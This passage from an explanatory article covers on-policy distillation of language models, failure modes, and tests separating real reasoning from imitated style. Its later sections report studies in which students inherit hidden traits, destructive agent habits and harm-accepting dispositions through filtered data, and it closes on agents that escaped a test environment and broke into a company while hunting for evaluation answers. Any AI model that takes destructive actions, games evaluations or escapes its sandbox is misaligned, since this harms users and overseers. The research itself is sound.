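On-policy distillation applies this idea to language models. "On-policy" means that the student's current policy, not the teacher, generates the training text. Thinking Machines, which names DAgger as an inspiration, describes the procedure as follows.

1. The student attempts a task and records the probability it gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher processes the student's text and calculates the probability it would have given to each of those tokens. It writes nothing itself, so this takes a single pass.
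3. For each token, the developer subtracts the logarithm of the teacher's probability from the logarithm of the student's.
4. An update makes tokens with a large positive difference less likely and those with a negative difference more likely. The student then makes new attempts.

The average of these differences over the student's own text is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's choices are from the teacher's:

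$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ is the teacher. If the student wrote a token to which it gave probability 0.6 and the teacher gave 0.03, the difference in log probability is $\log 20$, or about 3, a strong penalty. If the student gave the token 0.2 and the teacher gave it 0.5, the difference is about −0.9, which trains the student to write it more often.

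The divergence is called "reverse" because it averages over the student's text, so it penalises only what the student writes. Supervised fine-tuning averages over the teacher's text and penalises the student for everything the teacher might write that the student would not. Suppose the teacher uses two methods equally often and the student can manage only one. If the student always uses that one, its reverse KL is only 0.69, whereas fine-tuning would keep pushing it to produce both. Reverse KL therefore suits a model with limited capacity better.

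In one of the company's examples, the student had to work out how many whole ice cubes were left in a frying pan. The answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as arithmetic and gave a wrong number. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the misguided lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it was predictable from the text before it.

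Like reinforcement learning, the method can only adjust what the student already writes some of the time. Thinking Machines therefore begins with ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's output, which, much like priming, enables the student to produce tokens it didn't produce before.

The company's compute comparison began with Qwen3-8B-Base, fine-tuned on 400,000 prompts until it scored 60% on the 2024 AIME maths competition. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% with about 77,000 more prompts. By extrapolation, further fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. By this estimate, on-policy distillation took one-ninth of the compute if the fine-tuning data already exist, and one-thirtieth if the teacher model has to generate them.

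These figures cover only the rise from 60% to 70%. Both routes need the initial fine-tuning, and including it reduces the saving to a factor of roughly four. The fine-tuning baseline is also an extrapolation. In a better-documented comparison, Alibaba's Qwen team started from one fine-tuned model and reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. But distillation needs a teacher that already has the ability, and training that teacher also costs money.

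### When the teacher's scores do not help

Research in 2026 has mostly examined why on-policy distillation fails. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two 4-billion-parameter teachers that had broadly similar scores. The student learned more from the teacher that had been trained with reinforcement learning directly from the same kind of base model as the student. At the start, this teacher's most likely next tokens also overlapped more with the student's. The overlap with the other teacher caught up later in training, but the student's score with that teacher did not.

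They also used a weaker model to teach a stronger one. The student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning, and the teacher was the same model from before that training. The student fell back almost exactly to its old score. A second teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, scored slightly higher than the student but lowered the student's score to the same level. In both cases the student had moved towards its teacher's way of reasoning, which was the one it had used before it improved. A developer who picks the teacher with the highest benchmark score can therefore make the student worse.

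Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that the teacher must reason in a way compatible with the student's and have an ability that the student did not gain from its earlier training. If the two models reason too differently, the researchers recommend first fine-tuning the student on the teacher's trajectories, or using prompts from the teacher's own training. They also found that the teacher's scores become less reliable later in a long attempt. This is a serious limitation for agents, because DAgger relies on an expert who knows what to do wherever the learner ends up, but a language model judging the middle of a long, confused attempt would rarely have reached that point itself.

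Giving the teacher more information doesn't necessarily help either. In *More Informed Teachers, Less Reliable Supervision* (2026), a model answers questions using retrieved documents. With the evidence and the answer in its prompt, the teacher scored 93.1% on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, but the student it trained scored 40.9%. In another test on the same kind of task, a 14-billion-parameter student reached 58.7–60.9% when a 32-billion-parameter teacher scored its tokens, and 74.8% when it trained on the correct answers instead. A teacher that can see the answer doesn't need to search for it, so its token-by-token preferences may be of little use to a student that has to find it.

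Other work focuses training on the problems where the teacher can help most. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) samples eight answers to each problem from both models and gives priority to problems on which the teacher does better. It divides these into two groups. On problems the student never solves, it has to discover something new. On problems it solves less often than the teacher, it needs correction without losing what already works. Training can stall even with a suitable teacher. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports runs across several models and tasks that stopped improving while the student was still far from its teacher.

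### When the teacher is closed

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probability for every token the student wrote, which closed models rarely expose. Even with open models, as Kajitsuka and colleagues point out, the teacher and student may divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be compared token by token. Fine-tuning on sampled text avoids both obstacles but doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar positions.

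The simplest way round this is to use an open teacher from the same family as the student. If only a closed model is good enough, the developer can use the original form of DAgger, which means giving the teacher the student's unfinished attempt, having it write the next step, and fine-tuning the student on the reply. This costs more because the teacher has to write text instead of scoring it, and a single reply shows one acceptable next step but not how bad the student's own choice was. A closed teacher can also grade whole attempts against a rubric, though this risks reward hacking.

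Another option combines a fixed set of expert solutions with the student's own successes. *RASFT* has the student attempt a problem several times and calculates the share $\zeta$ of attempts that are right. It then trains on the expert's solution together with the student's correct ones, giving the expert's solution the weight

$$W = W_{\min} + (1 - \zeta)(W_{\max} - W_{\min})$$

The method gives the expert's solution the most weight when the student always fails and the least when it always succeeds. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six maths benchmarks was 10.7 before training, 13.5 after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.7 after training with this method. The model still scored 25.1 when trained without its own solutions, so much of the improvement comes from other changes to how the method weights tokens.

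The method discards the student's wrong attempts after counting them. The student trains on text it would naturally write, but it doesn't get the corrections that DAgger was designed to provide at the positions where it went wrong.

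## How to tell a learned behaviour from an imitated appearance

Every method described so far can produce a student that writes like its teacher. It is harder to establish that the student also works like its teacher, because the most obvious evidence is the student's text, and the student was trained to copy the teacher's text.

### Answers that only looked right

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues showed how misleading a model's text can be. They fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equally good or better.

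On automatic tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, however, the imitation models scored no higher than the models they had started from, and training on more of ChatGPT's output sometimes lowered their scores. In one example, a user asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitation model both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was wrong throughout. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject and has little time will miss such errors. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers', so using a judge model to count behaviours may produce the same mistake.

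This result dates from when students were trained on finished answers. Students trained on reasoning traces have since improved on tests marked by a program, where a confident tone doesn't raise the score. The improvement is real, but it is unclear whether the habits visible in the text produce it. Hu and colleagues found that the student they had trained on R1's competition solutions often wrote "wait" and "maybe", while models trained with reinforcement learning alone almost never did. The best of those models still solved about half of the competition problems, so a model can reason well without such words.

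### Effort that does not follow difficulty

A model that uses long reasoning for a purpose should reason longer on hard problems than on easy ones. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether distilled students do this. The first idiom in the title describes someone who tries to copy how people walk in the city of Handan, fails, and forgets their own walk.

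The researchers compared 14 models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, the six students that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs, and an ordinary instruction-tuned counterpart of each student. The problems came from an earlier study that had recorded how long people took to solve them. They covered arithmetic in figures, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, logical consistency, chains of relations, and everyday judgements about causes. For each model, the researchers counted the reasoning tokens on every problem and correlated the log of that count with the log of the human solving time.

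| | DeepSeek-R1 | Students | Counterparts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with human times | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Correlation with R1's pattern of effort | – | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Average accuracy | 96.2% | 90.0% | 85.7% |

(The paper gives R1's average as 97.2%, but its six scores average 96.2%.)

The second row compares which problems within each task took a model unusually long. The students closely matched the overall amount and spread of R1's reasoning, but they didn't take unusually long on the same problems. If anything, they were further from R1 on this measure than their counterparts were, although that difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.09$).

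Hu and colleagues also report that distillation multiplies a student's effort by about 2.44, however complex the problem is. The figure is less direct than it sounds. They divided each model's average number of tokens by its accuracy, then fitted a line through the origin that predicts the students' values from their counterparts'. The students were also more accurate, so their reasoning must have grown by slightly more, roughly 2.6 times. The factor also can't be the same for every problem. If a student wrote $k$ times as many tokens as its counterpart on each problem $i$, then

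$$\log(k\,C_i) = \log k + \log C_i$$

where $C_i$ is the counterpart's token count. Adding a constant to every value leaves a correlation unchanged, so the students would have kept their counterparts' 0.53. They fell to 0.34, which means that they lengthened some answers much more than others, in a way that followed human difficulty less closely.

How much this matters depends on whether human time is a good standard. People may be slow on a problem because they have to hold several facts in mind, which is easy for a language model. A student could respond sensibly to problems that are hard for it without responding to those that are hard for people. The link between reasoning length and human effort is also in dispute. Critics of the study that supplied the human times argued in *PNAS*, where it had appeared, that long reasoning might be a kind of performance rather than computation. The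 original researchers replied that its length tracks known sources of difficulty.

The accuracy figures are also evidence against the harshest reading. All six students scored higher on average than their counterparts, and on syllogisms the average rose from 83.9% to 96.4%. The exception was everyday judgements, on which three of the six students did worse. Several of the larger students scored 100% on three or four tasks, so extra effort could not have improved those scores.

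Two features of the design weaken the comparison further. DeepSeek fine-tuned most of these students from the raw base models, not the instruction-tuned versions, so this isn't strictly a before-and-after test. The researchers also had every model output its most likely next token at each step. DeepSeek advises against this setting for its distilled models because it can cause endless repetition, which would add length for reasons unrelated to the problem. Hu and colleagues conclude more broadly that human-like allocation of effort comes from reinforcement learning, not imitation. Their evidence for this comes from a single teacher, R1, which is almost ten times the size of the largest student.

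In extreme cases the reasoning never ends. *Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "formalistic long-time thinking" for a small model mechanically repeating the patterns of a large model's reasoning without its logic. Asked how to tell people that you study computer science without using either word, a distilled model went from "alternatively" to "wait" to "another way" and never answered. On a probability problem about people standing in a circle, a distilled model repeated the same phrase until the output ended. The first output would score highly on a count of reflective words.

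Yin and colleagues measured the problem by counting attempts that ended without an answer in the required format. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model they had fine-tuned on reasoning traces gave no answer to 1.8% of a set of planning puzzles. They then used direct preference optimisation to train it to prefer right solutions over wrong ones. The share without an answer rose to 93.6%, and accuracy fell from 12.4% to 2.0%. Several changes to this second stage, including keeping the fine-tuning loss alongside the new one, reduced the share to 9.0%. These figures therefore mostly measure damage from preference training, which can make a mild habit much worse.

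### What happens after "wait"

Reflection is the most visible habit that student models copy, and "wait" is by far its most common marker in R1's outputs. Blocking the word is one way to test what it contributes. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked 17 words, including "wait", "but", "check" and "maybe", by pushing their probability close to zero while the model wrote. The table shows results on the 2025 AIME maths competition and on EMMA-mini, a set of problems that require reasoning about images.

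| Model and test | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, words blocked | Change in length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AIME | 59.3% | 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 66.7% | 64.4% | −14% |
| QvQ-72B, EMMA-mini | 32.0% | 28.0% | −26% |
| Kimi-VL, EMMA-mini | 34.8% | 27.5% | −60% |

On AIME, which has 30 problems a year, no change in accuracy amounts to much more than one problem. The losses on images are larger. Blocking the words didn't stop the models from reflecting, so even the maths results don't show that reflection is useless. In one example, a model with the words blocked still noticed that one root of an equation was invalid and discarded it, but it announced and repeated this less than usual.

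Wang and colleagues ran these tests on models trained with reinforcement learning. In the earlier experiment, a distilled student lost 11 points on the 2024 competition when it could not write such words. Perhaps a student that learned by imitation depends more on these words because they always came before the check in its training data. The two experiments used different models and word lists, so this is only a possibility.

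Researchers can also leave the model's words unedited and see whether its answer changes after them. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning into 17 types, also examined what R1 and QwQ did after reaching an answer. Both models often checked it. The checks corrected only five of R1's wrong answers, and all five corrections concerned formatting. They corrected none of QwQ's wrong answers and made three of its right answers wrong.

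The models could check their answers better when prompted to. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which one of the models had failed to correct a wrong answer, and cut off the reasoning just after that answer. They then prompted the model to identify the cause of the error, consider what would have happened otherwise, and change its strategy. The model reached the right answer in 43 cases. But all 62 answers were wrong, so telling the model to look for the cause of an error gave it a strong hint. To judge the method, a developer would also need to know how many right answers the prompt turns into wrong ones, and how many wrong answers the model would correct if it were simply asked to try again.

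R1 and QwQ are popular teachers, but if their final checks rarely change anything, a student can copy those checks perfectly and gain little. The developer has then chosen the wrong behaviour to teach. A developer should therefore measure what a behaviour achieves in the teacher before trying to teach it. The results may differ for newer teachers, since Chen and colleagues found more effective self-monitoring in MiniMax-M2.

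### Training on the form alone

Researchers have also tried to separate form from substance in the demonstrations themselves. Dacheng Li and colleagues (2025) found that the overall logical structure of the reasoning mattered more than the content of individual steps, according to the summary in *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Lippmann and Yang (2025) made a stronger claim, that much of the gain from distillation comes from replicating style. According to *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026), Lippmann and Yang built a synthetic set of responses that all had the same systematic framing, and a model trained on it improved more than one trained on complex reasoning from a stronger model.

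How far these findings weaken the concern about superficial imitation depends on what counts as style. A framing that fixes the order of the steps in a response is also a procedure, and a student that follows it does part of the problem-solving. A small model may also learn more easily from uniform examples than from varied ones, whatever they contain. But the appearance of reasoning isn't enough by itself. In the puzzle experiments described earlier, students learned from wrong solutions but hardly at all from reasoning that belonged to a different puzzle.

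Ngo and Chattopadhyay tried the reverse, corrupting the style while mostly preserving the right answers, to protect a teacher from unauthorised copying. They had the teacher answer the same questions normally and in an unusual style, then calculated the average difference between its internal activations in the two cases. Adding this difference to the activations while the teacher writes pushes its writing towards the unusual style. In several model families, students trained on the altered text learned less.

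This is weaker support for the claim about style than it seems, because three of the four styles also change what the reasoning does. In one, the reasoning includes an irrelevant problem. In another, it follows a wrong path before correcting the mistake, and in the third, it is written as thinking aloud but never revisits a completed step. Someone who believes that student models learn real procedures would expect all three to do harm. Only the fourth style, dense technical jargon, mainly changes the wording, so results for jargon alone would be the fairest test.

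### Evidence that students learn more than words

*ReJump* compares reasoning without looking at its vocabulary. Zeng and colleagues represent each piece of reasoning as a tree in which every node is a partial solution and every branch leads to a step that builds on it. A second layer records the order in which the model visited the nodes and labels each move as calculation, verification or backtracking. They compare two trees by counting the insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other, and two sets of moves by how often one type of move follows another. Gemini 2.5 Pro builds the trees, and people who inspected those for maths problems judged about 80% of them correct.

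The table shows how similar Qwen2.5-14B and the student DeepSeek made from it are to R1. A score of 1 means identical. In the Game of 24, the player has to reach 24 from four given numbers.

| | Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths problems, tree | 0.715 | 0.728 |
| Maths problems, moves | 0.771 | 0.878 |
| Game of 24, tree | 0.360 | 0.426 |
| Game of 24, moves | 0.873 | 0.905 |

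The student came closer to R1 on all four measures, although the change in the maths trees was tiny. It explored, verified and backtracked more, as its teacher does, but its success rate, the share of its candidate solutions that were right, didn't improve.

Exploration can be useful even when each candidate answer is no more likely to be right. On the Game of 24, R1 and QwQ were right about as often per candidate as the ordinary models they came from, but they scored higher because they tried more candidates. If each candidate independently has a 30% chance of being right and the model recognises a right one, trying four candidates instead of one raises the chance of success from 30% to 76%. Recognition is easy in this game because the model only has to compare a number with 24. On a research question, it may have no such test, and trying more candidates may make the output longer without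 improving the answer.

A model can also imitate another more closely without reliably becoming more accurate. When Zeng and colleagues put one, two or three of R1's solutions into the prompts of DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the moves in the two models' solutions became steadily more like R1's, but their accuracy on maths problems didn't consistently improve.

These results don't necessarily contradict the comparison of reasoning length and human times, in which the students were no closer to R1 than their counterparts, because the two studies measure different things. *ReJump* describes what a model does within an answer, whereas the other study describes how a model divides its effort among problems. A student can reproduce its teacher's mixture of steps and still apply that mixture whether or not a problem needs it.

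*OPD-Aha* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of reflection that appears where it is needed, even though the training neither demonstrated nor rewarded reflection. The paper uses on-policy distillation to train models that answer questions about images. The teacher has a closer view of the relevant part of the image than the student does.

The advantage disappears when the student makes an early mistake. The teacher receives the same text as the student, and as sentences based on the mistake accumulate, the text influences the teacher more than the image does. Around the middle of failed answers, the teacher began to rate the student's wrong answer above the right one, so its scores no longer corrected the student.

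Qiu and colleagues recover the correction by running the teacher twice on the same text, once with the real image and once with a blank one. For each possible next token $v$, the difference

$$u(v) = \log p^{+}(v) - \log p^{0}(v)$$

measures what the image contributes, where $p^{+}$ is the teacher's probability with the real image and $p^{0}$ its probability with the blank. The student then learns from an adjusted target:

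$$q(v) \propto p^{+}(v)\,e^{\beta u(v)}$$

Suppose the misled teacher gives 60% to a token that continues the mistake and 2% to "wait", so the mistaken token is 30 times as likely. The image lowers the log probability of both tokens, the mistaken one by 1 and "wait" by only 0.1. With $\beta = 4$, the value used for the main results, the odds of "wait" against the mistaken token rise by a factor of $e^{3.6}$, or about 37. The student therefore learns to give "wait" a slightly higher probability than the mistaken token.

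During training, the student used reflective words more often before their frequency levelled off, and they remained more common at the stronger settings. Just before the student reflected, the adjusted target had suppressed the mistaken continuation more than the reflective words. This difference did not appear at matched positions in answers without reflection. After the student wrote a reflective word, its next tokens depended less on its earlier text and, after a short delay, more on the image. A student with 4 billion parameters averaged 80.4% accuracy on six visual benchmarks, compared with 76.4% for the standard version of the method.

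Unlike most counts of "wait", these measurements cover both when the student reflects and what follows. They don't prove that reflecting caused the higher accuracy, because the new target could have improved the student's answers and produced the words separately. Blocking the words in the trained student would help settle this. The method shows that a useful habit can develop when the training signal penalises the mistake the habit corrects, but it isn't a way to copy a habit observed in a larger model.

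### Habits of tool use

An agent's habits show in its actions as well as its words, but two agents may act alike simply because the task can only be completed one way. To cancel a flight, for example, every agent has to call the cancellation tool, but only some look up the reservation first. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore set aside the tools that every successful model used on a task and counted how often two models matched in their use of the optional ones. Two other scores compare the order in which agents act (looking up a record before changing it, checking it afterwards, retrying after an error) and how they reuse the output of earlier calls.

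To test a measure of similarity between agents, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 200 customer-service trajectories by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The student's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to R1, which had not taught it, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. A standard measure that compares the whole graph of tool calls rose by 0.23 for Claude and by 0.20 for R1. By that measure, the student seemed to become more like R1 too, probably because competent agents resemble one another. A claim that a student has acquired its teacher's habits therefore needs a control: a second model that did not teach it.

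Yang and colleagues compared commercial models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the similarity varied by type of behaviour. Among models from other companies, Moonshot's Kimi K2 in thinking mode was the closest. It agreed with Claude about optional tools 82.6% of the time, slightly more often than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 did (81.0%). On habits about the order of steps, such as checking a change after making it, Kimi scored 70.8%, below GPT-4.1's 74.6%. Similarity alone can't prove that Moonshot trained on Claude's output, but if it did, the choice of tools carried over better than the habit of checking.

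*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on Claude's attempts to repair software. On a scale where 0 means identical patterns of action and 1 means no overlap, the student was 0.25 from its teacher, while Claude models of different generations were about 0.52 apart. The same pair of actions, creating a file and then running a test, best distinguished both the teacher and the student from other agents. The comparison did not include the Qwen model before fine-tuning, so some of the resemblance may have existed already.

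The student had acquired its teacher's habits, but how closely it resembled the teacher had little to do with whether it succeeded. Attempts in which the student repaired the fault shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool patterns, and failed attempts shared 19.3%. This difference of about one point is too small to support Oderinwale's suggestion that closer mimicry might raise the success rate.

### Five tests for a trained student

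The easiest test is to report accuracy alongside behaviour frequency, measured on the same attempts, for the student before and after training. This reveals whether a behaviour became more common while task performance got worse, as happened when Jin and colleagues rewarded each behaviour. It can't show that the behaviour caused a gain in accuracy, because other effects of the training could raise both.

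A control matched for length tests whether extra text or searching, rather than the behaviour, caused the improvement. Gandhi and colleagues used placeholder tokens as this control for text. For a search agent, the developer has to match both the number of steps in the demonstrations and the number of searches allowed in the test. If a student trained without the behaviour then scores equally well, the improvement came from the longer attempts.

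A developer can test whether a check influences the answer by altering a step and running the rest of the attempt again. Chen and colleagues did this with reasoning on ten problems. They replaced a step with an incompatible alternative, let the model continue, and estimated how necessary the original step had been. On a scale from 0 to 1, necessity averaged 0.41 in the original reasoning and 0.88 after they pruned the steps that made little difference. With a search agent, the developer can alter what the check finds, for example by replacing the second source with one that contradicts the first. If the student still gives the same answer just as confidently, the second source did not influence it.

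The developer can use the same records to count how many answers the checks correct and how many they spoil. Suppose a student's checks correct 12 wrong answers and spoil 9 right ones over 200 attempts. The net gain is three answers, or 1.5 percentage points, which may not justify the extra tokens. When removing a check for comparison, the developer should remove the whole step and prevent the student from repeating it, since a model can keep checking without the words that usually signal a check.

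Another test looks at whether the behaviour appears where the student needs it, which rules out a fixed ritual. The developer can record the student's first answer to each problem and calculate

$$S = P(\text{check} \mid \text{first answer wrong}) - P(\text{check} \mid \text{first answer right})$$

A student that checks 80% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong, has $S = 0$. A student that checks 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones has $S = 0.4$, even though it checks less often overall. $S$ uses the student's own errors to determine when checking is needed, so it doesn't depend on what people find difficult. The developer should calculate $S$ for the teacher too, because large models can also check indiscriminately, as Qwen3-32B did on easy problems.

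Finally, testing a model on unfamiliar tasks shows whether a pattern works only on problems like those in the training data. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Sky-T1, a public set of reasoning traces from QwQ. The model's score on a maths benchmark barely moved, from 62.0 to 61.6, but its score for following instructions in English fell from 72.8 to 24.5.

Qiu and colleagues also tested their students on maths problems with images, which were not part of the training. The 4-billion-parameter student trained with the standard method scored below the untrained model on all eight measures, while the one trained with the adjusted target scored above it on all eight. At 9 billion parameters, the student trained with the standard method beat the untrained model on six of the eight. The same training can therefore transfer well to one size of student and badly to another, so developers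 have to run this test on the model they intend to use.

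## Unwanted behaviour that is copied along

A student can pass every test for the behaviour the developer wanted and still have learned other behaviour from the same trajectories. The student imitates every token of a selected trajectory, so demonstrations chosen because they show the teacher checking its work also teach the student which tool the teacher uses first, how long its plans are and how it responds to vague instructions.

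The developer can filter out faults that appear in the text, for example by discarding every trajectory in which the teacher deletes a file. Since 2025, however, several experiments have found that a student can acquire a teacher's tendencies from text that shows no sign of them.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning. They released their study as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026, as Hughes notes in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, a news report on the work. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

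1. Tell a model in its system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers with random ones.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

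A student trained on unrelated data from a teacher that favours cats may name cats more often than it did before. Cloud and colleagues found this consistently in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and less consistently in open models. Misaligned behaviour could also pass through unrelated data. Transfer was reliable mainly when the teacher and student started from the same model.

The theoretical explanation relies on that shared start. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters both models start from, and suppose that a little training moved the teacher to $\theta_0 + \Delta$ and gave it the trait. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how small changes to the parameters change the output. If the student takes one small step, scaled by $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

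$$\delta = \eta\,J^\top J\Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The product can't be negative, so a small step towards the teacher's output on number lists never moves the student against the change that produced the trait. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. The argument fails if the student starts from different parameters, because the same change $\Delta$ would have a different effect there. The argument also doesn't establish that the student moves far enough to show the trait.

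Nief and colleagues found that this often depends on details of the training. They used LoRA, a common method that needs relatively little compute because it leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them, whose rank limits how many directions it can use. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, it did so in 50.4% at rank 32, but in only 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256. When the researchers tested the rank-32 student without the system prompt used in training, the figure fell to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they used full fine-tuning, which updates all the parameters.

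They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. This is only partly reassuring, because many developers fine-tune small models with LoRA. OpenAI also doesn't disclose the fine-tuning method behind the strongest results, so nobody outside the company can check whether the explanation applies to them.

### Destructive habits in clean trajectories

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a dangerous habit can pass from one model to another through records of an agent's work. They fine-tuned a teacher model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks in which the right response was destructive, such as deleting a file or closing an account. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and producing reports. A filter discarded every plan that matched one of 25 word patterns related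 to deletion or named a destructive tool. In three repetitions, 64, 245 and 127 plans remained.

The researchers trained a fresh copy of Llama on the surviving plans and gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. The model could delete the file or take a reversible step, such as archiving it or flagging it for review.

Fine-tuning on plans in this format might change a student's behaviour whatever the teacher preferred, so Dang and colleagues added two control teachers. One had learned random harmless tasks. The other, the format-matched control, had learned the same 150 tasks in the same format, with a reversible tool in place of every destructive one. They also ran a multi-turn test in which students could inspect files and accounts before acting, and in which their actions took effect.

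| Student | Destructive first action, one turn | Destructive first action, several turns | Attempts ending in destruction, several turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Destructive teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls show that part of the one-turn increase does not come from the teacher's preference. The fine-tuned teachers wrote plans of about ten words with a single tool call, while the original Llama wrote about 65 words with three or four calls. A student that copies the short form commits to an action immediately, which is sometimes destructive. When students could investigate first, both control students were within 2 points of the untrained model on first actions, but the destructive teacher's student was still 20 points above the format-matched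 control.

The size of the effect is uncertain, since the one-turn rate was 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% in the three repetitions. The control students also had more training data, because the filter removed at most three of their teachers' 400 plans. The filtering itself might pass on the behaviour. If the destructive teacher tends to delete things on certain kinds of task, the filter removes those tasks and the student learns from an unusual selection. An auditor reading one plan at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them. Heavy filtering can't be the whole explanation, though, since transfer also occurred in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where most of the plans survived.

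Dang and colleagues could not find how the habit is passed on. The tools named in the remaining plans were, if anything, milder than those in the format-matched control, so a student that copied the visible choices should have become more cautious. They also had Qwen2.5-14B check the data for any hint of destruction, and it removed one plan out of 1,200. The average rate afterwards was 41.8%, no lower than before.

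The researchers withdrew an earlier claim about how the range of available actions affects transfer, which they had based on comparing test settings that differed in many other ways. In a new experiment they varied only the number of harmless alternatives. The student chose destruction 82.7% of the time with one alternative and 37.1% with ten. But the untrained model's rate fell even more, from 77.2% to 1.4%, so the decline comes from the task rather than the inherited habit. A test that offers a single alternative is also nearly useless, because almost any model will appear destructive.

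### Correct answers that carry a disposition

Ordinary distillation trains a student on explanations and answers, often from an unrelated teacher. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) studied this case. Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 written dilemmas, one to accept a risk of harm to people and the other to avoid it. These two teachers and the original model then answered the same science and maths questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version had answered correctly, and used only correct answers for training.

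The students were tested on ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation has to choose between meeting its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm.

| | Harm-accepting version | Original | Harm-avoiding version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B (the teacher) | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, taught by it | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
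| Granite-4.1-8B, taught by it | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The two altered teachers are 31 points apart, their Qwen students 28, and their students based on Granite, an IBM model from a different family, 23. All of Qwen3-32B's students also improved at the kind of question they had trained on, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would be satisfied. The effect was weaker with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teacher, and its three Granite students hardly differed.

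The two altered Qwen teachers would have chosen different next tokens at only about 2% of positions, often at ordinary words such as "how" and "held". When Tang and Yen left those positions out of the loss, the gap between students fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions made little difference. Paraphrasing the answers with another model sometimes reduced the gap but never removed it. Even on-policy distillation, where the students train on their own text, produced gaps of 7 and 9 points.

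These results don't contradict the argument about shared starting parameters, which explains how a trait can pass through meaningless data. An explanation of a physics problem has meaning, and its wording may reflect the writer's priorities in ways any model can learn. Tang and Yen planted the dispositions deliberately, so the differences between ordinary teachers may be smaller. Like Dang and colleagues, they trained small additions to their models. It is unknown whether full fine-tuning would weaken these effects, as it did for favourite animals.

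### Teachers that cheat

Cheating can pass to a student more simply, because it is in the trajectory the student trains on. But that trajectory also looks like a success. In an extreme case of cheating in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

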